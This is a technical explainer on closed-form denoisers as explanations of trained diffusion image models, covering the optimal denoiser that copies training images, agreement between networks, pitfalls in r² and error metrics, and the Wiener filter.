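# Closed-form denoisers as explanations of trained diffusion models

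## Diffusion models and the exact formula that only copies its training images

A diffusion model generates images, or other data such as video and sound, by starting from random noise and using a neural network to remove the noise step by step. To train the network, engineers add noise to a collection of images and adjust the network until it recovers the originals well. The trained network can then turn new noise into images that resemble the collection without repeating it.

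Nobody can tell from a network's millions of parameters why it turns particular noise into a particular face, so several research groups have tried to explain this with explicit formulas. Such a formula, called a closed-form or analytic denoiser, uses the training images but no trained network. Researchers test it by checking whether it predicts the picture that a given network makes from given noise. One such formula follows directly from the way diffusion models train. No network can do better on the training objective, but the formula generates only copies of the training images.

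### Adding noise and taking it away

We treat a clean image x as a list of pixel values, which for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. The noisy version is z = x + σε, where ε is a list of independent random numbers from the standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and σ is the noise level. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses noise levels from 0.002 to 80 on images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. At σ = 80, z is practically pure noise.

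A denoiser is a function D(z; σ) that takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image. Training repeats one exercise many times over: pick a training image, pick a noise level, add noise, run the network, and nudge its parameters so as to reduce the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\,\big\|D(x+\sigma\varepsilon;\sigma)-x\big\|^2 .$$

When a noisy image could have come from several clean images, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. At high noise, a good denoiser therefore returns a blur, and one pass is not enough to produce a clear picture.

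What makes repeated denoising work is a link between the denoiser and the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. The score points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. Tweedie's formula gives it in terms of the best possible denoiser:

$$\nabla_z \log p(z;\sigma)=\frac{D(z;\sigma)-z}{\sigma^2}.$$

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trace the result to statistical work by Robbins in 1956 and Miyasawa in 1961. The proof is short. If the clean image x were known, z would follow a Gaussian centred on x, and the gradient of its log-density would be (x − z)/σ². When x is unknown, the gradient is the average of (x − z)/σ² over all the clean images that could have produced z, weighted by their probability given z. The best denoiser returns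 the average of x under those same weights.

A sampler uses the score to walk from high noise to none. The deterministic version follows the differential equation dz/dσ = (z − D(z; σ))/σ, and its simplest numerical step, from σ down to a lower level σ′, is

$$z'=\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,z+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)D(z;\sigma).$$

Each step keeps part of the current noisy image and replaces the rest with the denoiser's estimate. The result is a little less noisy, so the next estimate is a little sharper. With a refined version of this step, Karras and colleagues needed 35 network evaluations to generate one image in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs.

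A deterministic sampler adds no randomness after the start, so the initial noise image, the seed, fixes the output. If two denoisers receive the same seed, any difference between their pictures comes from the denoisers. Many samplers inject fresh noise at every step, and with these the starting image has very little effect on the output. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, ran pretrained face networks with such a sampler and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for images that match up to brightness scaling and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.91 between runs that shared the injected noise and 0.02 between runs that did not. Changing the starting noise while keeping the injected noise fixed still left a similarity of 0.89. A fair comparison of denoisers with a noise-adding sampler therefore has to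 use the same whole sequence of noise for each.

### The denoiser with the lowest possible loss

Suppose the training set holds N images, x₁ to x_N. At a fixed noise level the training loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int \mathcal N(z;x_i,\sigma^2 I)\,\big\|D(z;\sigma)-x_i\big\|^2\,dz,$$

where 𝒩(z; xᵢ, σ²I) is the Gaussian density centred on training image xᵢ. If D may be any function at all, its value at one noisy image places no constraint on its value at another. The loss therefore splits into a separate small problem at every z. Setting the derivative with respect to D(z; σ) to zero gives the solution, which Karras and colleagues derive in this way:

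$$D^*(z;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(z)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(z)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|z-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\|z-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

This is the optimal denoiser, a weighted average of the training images. The posterior weight wᵢ is the probability that z came from training image xᵢ. The weights are a softmax, meaning that the exponentials of the negative squared distances are normalized to sum to one. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, call the sampler that uses this formula the ideal score machine.

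Because of the exponential, a small difference in distance produces a large difference in weight. If σ = 0.3 and the squared distances from z to two training images differ by 1.8, the nearer image gets e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times the weight of the other. Spread over 3,072 pixel values, that difference in squared distance is about 0.0006 per value.

The smallest example has one pixel and two training "images", −1 and +1. The ratio of the two weights is then exp(2z/σ²), and the average works out to

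$$D^*(z;\sigma)=\tanh(z/\sigma^2).$$

At z = 0.5 and σ = 1, the output is 0.46 because +1 is the more likely origin, with a weight of 0.73, but −1 still has a weight of 0.27. At the same z with σ = 0.3, the odds are about 67,000 to 1 in favor of +1, and the output is 1 to four decimal places. Using the formula in the sampler, with steps of 0.2 in σ, gives the following path.

| Noise level σ | Sample z | Denoiser output tanh(z/σ²) |
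|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

The sample barely moves in the first step because the output is close to it. As the noise level falls, the weights shift towards +1 and the output moves closer to +1 than the sample is. The sample then moves towards the output, and its new position shifts the weights further. A sample at −0.5 would take the mirror-image path to −1. Near zero the output is about z/σ², so the denoiser moves samples towards the mean of the data while σ is above 1, and towards one of the two training values once σ drops below 1. Karras and colleagues sketch this two-point case and find something similar when they compute the optimal denoiser on CIFAR-10. At high noise it returns the dataset mean, and the change from one denoising target to another happens within a fairly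 narrow range of noise levels.

Kamb and Ganguli describe the mechanism for full-sized images as positive feedback. The closer a sample lies to a training image, the larger that image's posterior weight, and the more strongly the formula pulls the sample toward it. The same result follows from a more general argument that doesn't trace individual paths. The deterministic sampler, run with the exact score, reverses the noising process exactly, so it must end at the distribution where the noising started. For a finite training set, that distribution consists of N isolated points, which are the training images.

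### Networks that miss the minimum

Networks train on this loss, and a network that reached its minimum would only reproduce training images. In practice, they make new ones. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports that an exhaustive search of a public CIFAR-10 model found no extractable training image, and that in 300,000 samples, near-copies of training images were no more common than near-copies of photographs outside the training set. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model has to come from its failure to learn the ideal score. The errors must also be systematic, since arbitrary errors would produce arbitrary pictures and these networks produce plausible ones.

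When the training set is small enough, networks do reach the minimum. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared images from networks trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes with those from the optimal denoiser. On the smallest subsets, the two matched closely and the training loss fell to its theoretical minimum. As the subsets grew, the match disappeared and the networks produced new images. Minimizing the loss therefore leads to copying, but something about the networks prevents them from reaching that minimum once there is more data than they can store.

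That something may lie in how the networks are built. Four designs recur in this literature.

A *convolutional network* applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Shifting the input therefore shifts the output in the same way (translation equivariance), and each output pixel depends only on a window of nearby input pixels (locality). The size of that window is the network's receptive field.

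A *ResNet*, or residual network, is a deep stack of layers in which each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. If the layers are convolutional and keep the image at full size, the receptive field grows by only a few pixels per layer.

A *U-Net* shrinks the image in stages, then enlarges it back to its original size, with direct links between stages of equal resolution. The shrinking widens the receptive field quickly. For example, the U-Net that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used for faces of 80 by 80 pixels has a receptive field of 92 by 92. Many U-Nets also contain self-attention layers, which let every image position use information from every other.

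A *diffusion transformer*, or DiT, cuts the image into small squares and processes them with self-attention throughout, so each output pixel can depend on any part of the image.

### Different networks, the same picture

Different network designs seem to miss the minimum in similar ways, so each may not need its own formula. Zhang and colleagues gave the same seeds to seven CIFAR-10 models, which included U-Nets and a transformer and differed in training loss, noising scheme and sampler. The models produced nearly identical pictures, and even the least similar pair agreed on 70% of seeds by a copy-detection measure. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator that also turn random numbers into pictures, showed no such agreement.

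All of those models were trained on the same photographs, so their outputs may have matched because of the shared data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues ruled this out by splitting a collection of celebrity faces into two halves with no image in common and training a U-Net on each. They varied the number of training images from 1 to 100,000. With up to 100 images, each network reproduced faces from its own half, so their outputs differed. At 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training faces. At 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face from the same noise, and that face resembled no image in either half. There were exceptions. For one seed, the two sampling paths split about midway and ended at faces of different people.

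The face experiment used a sampler that adds noise, and the networks shared the same injected noise. Given the measurements of Emmerling and colleagues, the starting image alone therefore cannot explain why the networks produced nearly identical pictures. However, the conclusion does not depend on that sampler. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs, sampled them deterministically, and again got nearly identical pictures.

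Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and used a deterministic sampler. Images generated from the same seed resembled each other across both architectures and both training sets, and were closer to each other than to the nearest training image. Models that work on compressed images show the same effect. In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026), models trained on disjoint subsets generated images from the same noise with an average similarity above 0.72, compared with 0.37 for unrelated pairs.

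Wang and colleagues also offer a reason for this agreement. An adversarial network or an autoencoder can compensate for a rotation of its random inputs and still produce the same collection of pictures, so two training runs may settle on different rotations. This can't happen in a diffusion model, because the data distribution determines the score. Two large random halves of a dataset have almost the same mean and covariance, and these statistics nearly determine the score at high noise, where the broad layout of a picture forms. When the researchers deliberately split the data so that the halves differed in these statistics, the networks agreed much less.

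Agreement requires enough data: in the same experiments, networks trained on 1,000 images or fewer mostly copied their training images, while those trained on 3,000 or more did not, though the threshold varied with network capacity and image size. In theory, arbitrary data would require a number of images exponential in the number of pixels. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) examines this mismatch between theory and experiment.

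Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, supply the main counter-evidence. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same seeds. The standard version, with three shrinking stages, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four stages the network mostly copied, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Cutting the number of channels blurred the output. Replacing the usual border of zeros with a wrap-around border made the network generate faces without regard to position in the frame. A thousand images is close to the point where copying begins, which probably magnifies some of these differences. More data would not obviously fix the wrap-around border's effect, though, since that border removes the network's only cue to absolute position. The agreement that Zhang, Kadkhodaie and Wang found holds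 among well-tuned designs with plenty of data, and a formula for less conventional networks would have to account for their design.

Agreement between networks also doesn't prove that they have learned the true data distribution. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses linear models exactly and shows that two of them can converge on the same outputs before either has found the main direction along which the data vary. This is less of a problem for predicting a network's output, because errors that networks share are as predictable as correct outputs. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) starts from this position: the optimal denoiser matches real networks poorly, but the networks depart from it in a consistent way, so a suitable change to the formula could fit many of them at once.

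## How a formula is compared with a network, image by image

Deterministic sampling makes it simple, in outline, to measure whether a change to the optimal denoiser brings it closer to real networks. A researcher draws a seed, runs the sampler once with the network as denoiser and once with the formula, and compares the two final images pixel by pixel to get a score. The researcher repeats this for a hundred or a thousand seeds and reports the median or mean score.

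Comparing outputs image by image is stricter than the usual test of an image generator, which checks only whether a batch of generated pictures resembles a batch of real ones. A formula could pass the usual test and still produce a dog whenever the network produces a truck from the same input.

### Running the comparison

If the network takes a class label such as "truck", the formula must be given the same label. Kamb and Ganguli drew 100 noise images for each network, plus a label for each image if the network needed one. They also ran the optimal denoiser on the same inputs to see how well simply copying training images would match the network's outputs.

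The formulas are slow, because most of them compare the noisy image with the whole training set at every step. Researchers therefore economize on seeds or on steps. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion*, speed up existing formulas by searching only part of the training set, and even they use just 10 sampling steps by default. Four studies made these choices:

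| Study | Seeds | Sampling steps | Published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | 100 per network | formula 20; network 20 or 150 | median r² |
| *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* | 100, with four trained networks per setting | formula 20; network 100 | median r², mean squared error |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 1,000 per dataset | 18 noise levels for 32-pixel images, 40 for 64-pixel images | mean r², mean squared error |
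| Shang and colleagues | 128 | 10; also 100 on ImageNet | mean r², mean squared error |

The number of steps affects a deterministic sampler's output at 10 or 20 steps, but stops mattering once there are enough steps for the sampler to converge to a single path. When Kamb and Ganguli raised the network's steps from 20 to 150 and left the formula at 20, the median score of their main formula rose in ten of eleven configurations, in one case from 0.75 to 0.85, and stayed the same in the other. One might have expected the best match when the network and the formula used the same coarse steps, and they do not explain why this was not the case.

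The number of steps can change which formula performs better. Shang and colleagues tested two variants of one formula on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The variants differ in how they compute the posterior weights. The variant that performed better at 10 steps performed worse at 100, both with and without class labels.

The precision of the comparison depends on the number of seeds. With 1,000 seeds, Niedoba and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.01 for most of their patch-based formulas on CIFAR-10. With the same spread, 100 or 128 seeds would give a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than some of the differences between formulas in the literature. Two formulas tested on the same seeds can be compared more precisely, because a seed that is hard for one is often hard for the other, but only if the researcher calculates the standard error of the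 difference. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* probably reports error bars that are too narrow, because it treats 100 seeds run through four networks as 400 independent samples. The four networks share the same seeds, and, as the previous section showed, well-trained networks tend to generate the same image from the same seed.

### One step or the whole path

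Comparing single estimates takes less compute than comparing full sampling runs. The researcher gives the network and the formula the same noisy image and compares their estimates of the clean one. Niedoba and colleagues do this with 1,000 noisy test images at each noise level and plot the error against σ. The noisy image can also come from partway through a sampling run. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2025), compares formulas with networks during both noising and sampling.

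A small error in this test doesn't guarantee a small error in the finished picture. Suppose that the network is D and that the formula returns D + e, where e is the error that the single-step test measures. Let δ be the gap between the noisy images that the two runs have reached at noise level σ. Putting both denoisers into the sampler's step from the previous section gives, for small gaps,

$$\delta' \approx \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,\delta+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)\big(J\delta+e\big),$$

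where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. The new gap depends on the fresh error e and also on how the network responds to the gap that already exists. If J multiplies a gap by less than 1, the step shrinks it. If J multiplies it by more than 1, the step enlarges it, even when the formula makes no further mistakes.

Errors can cancel, and the clearest case is a linear denoiser that multiplies each spatial frequency of the image by its own factor m, which depends on the noise level. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* solves the sampler's equation for this case. In the notation used here, a component of the image that starts with strength a₀ at the highest noise level ends with strength

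$$a_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\int \big(1-m(\sigma)\big)\,d\ln\sigma\Big).$$

The final strength of a component depends only on the integral of m. Suppose a formula's factor m is 0.1 too high while σ falls from 4 to 2, and 0.1 too low while σ falls from 2 to 1. The component is then 7% too strong at σ = 2 and exactly right at σ = 1, although the single-step test would show an error throughout.

The one-pixel example with training values −1 and +1 illustrates the opposite case. Near z = 0, its optimal denoiser multiplies small differences by 1/σ², which exceeds 1 when σ is below 1. Solving the sampler's equation there shows that a tiny gap between two samples grows about 47-fold as σ falls from 1 to 0.3. If the samples lie on opposite sides of zero, they finish at −1 and +1. Real networks also have points where small differences lead to different images, as with the seed from which Kadkhodaie's two networks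 generated different people.

The two tests measure different things, so improving one result may not improve the other. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted a formula to reduce its single-step error against a network, but the mean squared error of its finished pictures on FFHQ, a set of face photographs, rose slightly from 0.0448 to 0.0463. This may be partly because they tuned the formula against one network and scored it against another.

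The single-step test is still useful for finding the noise levels at which a formula fails. Niedoba and colleagues found the largest errors at intermediate noise. The test is also used to set a formula's free parameters, which can give the formula information about the network it is meant to predict. Kamb and Ganguli follow the network's sampling runs, try a range of patch sizes at each noise level, and keep the size whose noise estimates best match the network's by cosine similarity. This fits only one number per noise level, far too few to encode any particular picture, but it does make their formula depend on the network. Niedoba and colleagues guard against overfitting by testing on a different network. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* picks the patch sizes that best denoise held-out photographs, without using the network.

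### Two quantities with one name

The simplest score for comparing finished pictures is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 divides this error by four, so errors from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scale.

The score r² avoids this problem, but the name stands for two quantities. Write y for the network's pixel values, f for the formula's, and ȳ and f̄ for their averages over the image. The squared correlation is

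$$\rho^2=\frac{\big[\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(f_i-\bar f)\big]^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2},$$

and the coefficient of determination is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-f_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

Squared correlation measures how well the formula's image would match the network's after the best possible adjustment of brightness and contrast. The coefficient of determination, calculated without any adjustment, compares the formula's error with that of a uniform grey image at the network image's average brightness, which would score 0.

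Suppose that the network produces an image of four pixels, (0, 2, 4, 6).

| Formula's image | Squared correlation | Coefficient of determination |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 4, 6), identical | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5), half the contrast | 1 | 0.75 |
| (2, 6, 0, 4), unrelated | 0 | −1 |
| (6, 4, 2, 0), the negative | 1 | −3 |

In the second row, the squared errors add up to 5 and the total squared variation in the network's image is 20, so the coefficient of determination is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. In the third row, the formula's image has the same mean and variance as the network's but no correlation with it. The squared errors add up to 40, so the coefficient is 1 − 40/20 = −1. A photographic negative of the network's image would get a perfect squared correlation, because squaring removes the minus sign from its correlation of −1.

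One identity connects the two scores. If s is the formula's contrast (its standard deviation) divided by the network's, and b is the difference in average brightness in units of the network's standard deviation, then

$$R^2=\rho^2-(s-\rho)^2-b^2 .$$

The coefficient of determination therefore can't exceed the squared correlation. If a formula's picture is too bright by 0.3 standard deviations, that error lowers the coefficient of determination by 0.09 but doesn't change the squared correlation.

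Shang and colleagues say they report the coefficient of determination, and their negative scores for the optimal denoiser, such as −0.40 on CIFAR-10, are consistent with that. Niedoba and colleagues give no definition, but their score is almost certainly the coefficient of determination too, because it averages −0.14 for the optimal denoiser on the same dataset, and an average of squares cannot be negative.

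It is unclear whether Kamb and Ganguli's r² is a squared correlation or a coefficient of determination. They call it "pixelwise r²", head their table columns "Corr." and describe their plots as showing correlations. All the medians in their tables are positive, even those of the optimal denoiser, which go as low as 0.14. This suggests squared correlation but doesn't prove it, since the median of a coefficient of determination can also be positive. Shang and colleagues, however, say they report the coefficient of determination following Kamb and Ganguli and also Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. Kamb and Ganguli's conference talk also uses "pixelwise" r² without giving a formula. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, which they wrote with Henry Hunt, uses the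 same phrase and doesn't clarify which measure it means. Kamb and Ganguli's published code should settle the question.

The doubt matters most when readers compare scores across these two groups of papers. If Kamb and Ganguli used squared correlation, their scores are higher than the later measure would give, by the sum of the two penalty terms in the identity. The difference is small for a formula whose images have nearly the right contrast and brightness, but large for the optimal denoiser. An image with the right mean and variance and a correlation of 0.5 has a squared correlation of 0.25 and a coefficient of determination of 0.

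### What a high score can hide

Both versions of r² depend heavily on large-scale layout. Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. In natural photographs, the power of a wave falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the number of cycles across the image. The number of distinct waves between k and 2k grows as k², because an image is two-dimensional. These two trends cancel, so each octave, or doubling of frequency, holds roughly the same share of the image's variance.

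A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about four octaves: 1 to 2 cycles, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 to 16. A formula that reproduced the two coarsest octaves perfectly and left the others blank would capture half the variance and score 0.5 on both measures, but its picture would show nothing smaller than about four pixels across. It could show a pale shape on a dark background but not an eye. In real photographs the power falls a little more slowly, with an exponent of about 1.7 to 1.9 according to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, so the fine octaves hold somewhat more variance. The same formula would then score between 0.40 and 0.47.

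A formula that fills the fine octaves with detail of the right strength in the wrong places scores worse than one that leaves them blank. Its squared correlation falls to 0.25 and its coefficient of determination to 0. A blurred picture therefore gets a higher pixel score than a sharp one with misplaced detail, although a viewer might find the sharp one more like the network's output. The optimal denoiser is affected most and usually scores lowest, because its outputs are real photographs, with sharp detail throughout.

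Changes that viewers notice may also not show clearly in the scores. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* reports that as its networks trained for longer, their pictures drifted away from the formula's, and that the drift was more obvious to the eye than in r² or mean squared error. By contrast, Niedoba and colleagues raised r² on CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to as much as 0.76 with their adjustments, but judged the new pictures very similar to the old ones.

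Mean squared error and average r² can disagree about which formula is better, even when r² is the coefficient of determination and both scores come from the same pictures. The reason is that r² divides each picture's error by that picture's own variance before averaging. An error that hardly counts in a picture with strong contrast can ruin the score of a pale one. Take two network pictures with variances of 0.40 and 0.04, and two formulas, A and B:

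| | Error on high-contrast picture | Error on low-contrast picture | Mean squared error | Mean r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.45 |
| Formula B | 0.120 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.75 |

A has the smaller average error and B the higher average r².

In practice, r² and mean squared error can rank two formulas in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, Niedoba and colleagues found that the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, had a better r² than a patch-based formula called PSPC-Flex (0.72 against 0.67) but a worse mean squared error (0.055 against 0.042). If they computed r² picture by picture, the patch formula must have done relatively badly on low-contrast pictures. Shang and colleagues found a similar reversal on celebrity faces between the Wiener filter and Kamb and Ganguli's formula, but the mean squared errors, 0.012 and 0.011, differ only in the last digit. A claim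 that one formula beats another is safer when it holds on both measures.

The choice between mean and median also matters, because the coefficient of determination has no lower limit and a few seeds at which the two runs diverge can lower the mean a lot. If 90 seeds out of 100 score 0.9 and the other 10 score −1, the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.71. The median describes the typical seed and doesn't reflect the failures. The mean includes them, but a formula that is slightly wrong everywhere can have the same mean as one that is badly wrong on a few seeds. Kamb and Ganguli's scatter plots, which show one point per seed, are more informative than either number.

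### Reference points for a score

An r² of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what other denoisers would score on the same seeds. The optimal denoiser provides a baseline, because its score shows how much agreement comes from copying a training image that suits the noise. In the 150-step runs of Kamb and Ganguli, this baseline was 0.41 for a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 for one trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Pictures of the same kind of garment look alike, so even a copied one matches fairly well. A score of 0.9 is therefore a stronger result on CIFAR-10 than on FashionMNIST. Kamb and Ganguli also report that their formula beat the optimal denoiser on at least 92% of seeds in every one of those runs. This measure is robust because it doesn't require a common scale across images.

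The optimal denoiser is a weak baseline, however, and beating it shows only that the network isn't copying its training images. The Wiener filter is a better baseline. It uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, so a formula that draws on individual images or patches has to beat it to justify the added complexity. The filter is hard to beat, with an r² of around 0.7 on all three of Niedoba's datasets.

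The agreement between two trained networks gives a reasonable upper limit on how closely a formula should match a network. Two networks never match perfectly, and a formula that doesn't take a network's design into account can hardly be expected to predict that network better than another network does. Niedoba and colleagues measured this agreement by running DDPM++ and NCSN++ from the same 1,000 seeds on each dataset. Both are U-Net designs for which Karras and colleagues published trained versions.

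| Dataset | r² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.93 | 0.015 |
| FFHQ, human faces | 0.94 | 0.012 |
| AFHQ, animal faces | 0.85 | 0.025 |

A formula with an r² of 0.7 is 0.23 below the ceiling on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15 below it on AFHQ. Part of the formula's apparent error on AFHQ's animal faces comes from variation among the networks.

This ceiling applies to formulas that aim to describe networks in general. A formula with parameters fitted to one network could exceed it by capturing that network's peculiarities. The figures come from two closely related designs, and less similar designs might agree less.

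The choice of target network can matter as much as the choice of formula. On AFHQ, Shang and colleagues scored Lukoianov's formula at 0.70 against a U-Net whose self-attention layers they had removed, and at 0.52 and 0.54 against two networks from Karras and colleagues. A ceiling measured for one kind of network therefore can't be used for another. Kamb and Ganguli report no ceiling for their small convolutional networks.

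## Gaussian and smoothed formulas

The optimal denoiser copies its training images because it can be any function. One early fix keeps the training loss but allows only linear denoisers, which gives the Wiener filter. Another keeps the optimal denoiser but averages its output over nearby inputs, so that samples fall between training images.

### The best linear denoiser

A linear denoiser has the form D(z) = Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed image. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to b to zero gives b = (I − W)μ, where μ is the mean training image. With that b, the loss becomes

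$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W(x-\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)-(x-\mu)\big\|^2 .$$

Setting its derivative with respect to W to zero gives W(Σ + σ²I) = Σ. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together across the training set. The best linear denoiser is therefore

$$D(z;\sigma)=\mu+\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

*Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* (Li, Dai and Qu, 2024) proves this for any data with a finite mean and covariance. The filter is also called the Gaussian denoiser because it would be the best denoiser of any kind if images followed a Gaussian distribution.

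The filter is easier to read in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated patterns u₁, u₂, … along which the training images vary. If λₖ is the variance along uₖ, then

$$D(z;\sigma)=\mu+\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma^2}\,\big[u_k\cdot(z-\mu)\big]\,u_k .$$

The filter measures how much of each pattern the noisy image contains, shrinks that amount, and adds the results to the mean image. It keeps more of a pattern whose variance is large compared with the noise.

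| Noise level σ | Kept of a component with variance 4 | Kept of a component with variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 96% |

### From seed to image in one step

With this denoiser the sampler's equation splits into a separate equation for each component. If c is the amount of component k in z − μ, then dc/dσ = cσ/(λₖ + σ²), and c is proportional to √(λₖ + σ²) along the whole path. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, use this solution to write the final image directly in terms of the seed z_T at the starting noise level σ_T:

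$$\hat x=\mu+\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\sigma_T^2}}\;\big[u_k\cdot(z_T-\mu)\big]\,u_k .$$

Suppose sampling starts at σ_T = 80 and the seed contains +80 of a component with variance 4. The scaling factor is √(4/(4 + 80²)) ≈ 0.025, so the final image contains about +2 of that component, which is one standard deviation of the data, just as +80 was one standard deviation of the noise. Predicting the image takes one matrix multiplication and no sampling steps.

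The solution also gives the order in which features appear. At noise level σ, the denoiser's estimate of a component with variance λₖ has reached a fraction √(λₖ/(λₖ + σ²)) of its final strength. A component with variance 4 is 71% complete at σ = 2, while one with variance 0.25 reaches 71% only at σ = 0.5. Coarse patterns account for most of the variance in photographs, and Wang and Vastola use this to explain why diffusion models generate the layout first and the details later.

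### Where trained networks are nearly linear

Wang and Vastola tested the formula on three networks from Karras and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10, human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQ). They fed in pure noise at many noise levels and compared the network's score with the formula's. At noise levels above 1.08, the formula accounted for more than 99% of the network's score, measured by squared length.

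This test is easy to pass at high noise. The score is (D − z)/σ², and both denoisers receive the same z. At σ = 10 the noise is about 20 times larger than the variation in the images, so a denoiser that always returned uniform grey would also pass the 99% mark.

Their comparison of sampling paths is more informative. When both started from the same seed, the network's and the formula's noisy images stayed within a mean squared error of 0.01 of each other until σ fell to about 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on the two face datasets. The optimal denoiser's path was slightly closer to the network's at first, but it diverged once σ dropped below 15 and ended much further from it than the formula's did.

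The trained network, the optimal denoiser and the Wiener filter should all agree at very high noise. The optimal denoiser's posterior weights are then nearly equal, and to first order wᵢ ≈ [1 + (z − μ)·(xᵢ − μ)/σ²]/N. Averaging the training images with these weights gives μ + Σ(z − μ)/σ², which is also the high-noise form of the Wiener filter. The approximation is guaranteed only when σ is well above the square root of the total variance, which is roughly 28 for CIFAR-10. The networks followed the Wiener filter at noise levels far below that, where the optimal denoiser no longer matched it.

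The formula's finished pictures matched the network's in colours, background, layout and the shading of faces, but not in edges or textures. They were closer to the network's pictures than the optimal denoiser's were, in pixel error and on almost every perceptual measure Wang and Vastola tried.

They also used the formula to replace the first part of sampling. On CIFAR-10, jumping straight to σ = 12.9 cut the number of network evaluations from 35 to 25 and left image quality nearly unchanged (a Fréchet inception distance of 1.93 against 1.96, where lower is better). On human faces, jumping to σ = 11.7 raised the distance from 2.46 to 2.84, so even small early differences between the formula and the network can matter.

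Li and colleagues tested linearity without assuming any formula. A linear denoiser gives the same result whether two noisy images are mixed before or after denoising. For well-trained networks, the cosine similarity between the two results stayed above 0.96 at every noise level. They then trained a linear model to imitate a network at each of ten noise levels from 80 down to 0.002. The linear models were almost identical to the Wiener filter, with a root-mean-square difference in output below 0.05 at all ten levels.

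Li and colleagues interpret this match as a bias of diffusion models towards Gaussian structure, but much of it would occur anyway. The ideal denoiser returns the average clean image given z, and that average has the same covariance with z as the clean image itself. Its best linear approximation is therefore the Wiener filter, however non-Gaussian the data. Any network that denoises nearly ideally will pass this test. Stronger evidence of linearity is how little of the network's output the linear model leaves unexplained, and this depends on the noise level:

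- From σ = 80 down to 20, the filter's output differs from the network's by less than 0.05 per pixel value, on images with a standard deviation of about 0.5.
- Between 20 and 0.1, the network is clearly nonlinear, and most of the recognizable content forms here.
- Below 0.1 the difference is again under 0.05, but only because both denoisers return their input almost unchanged.

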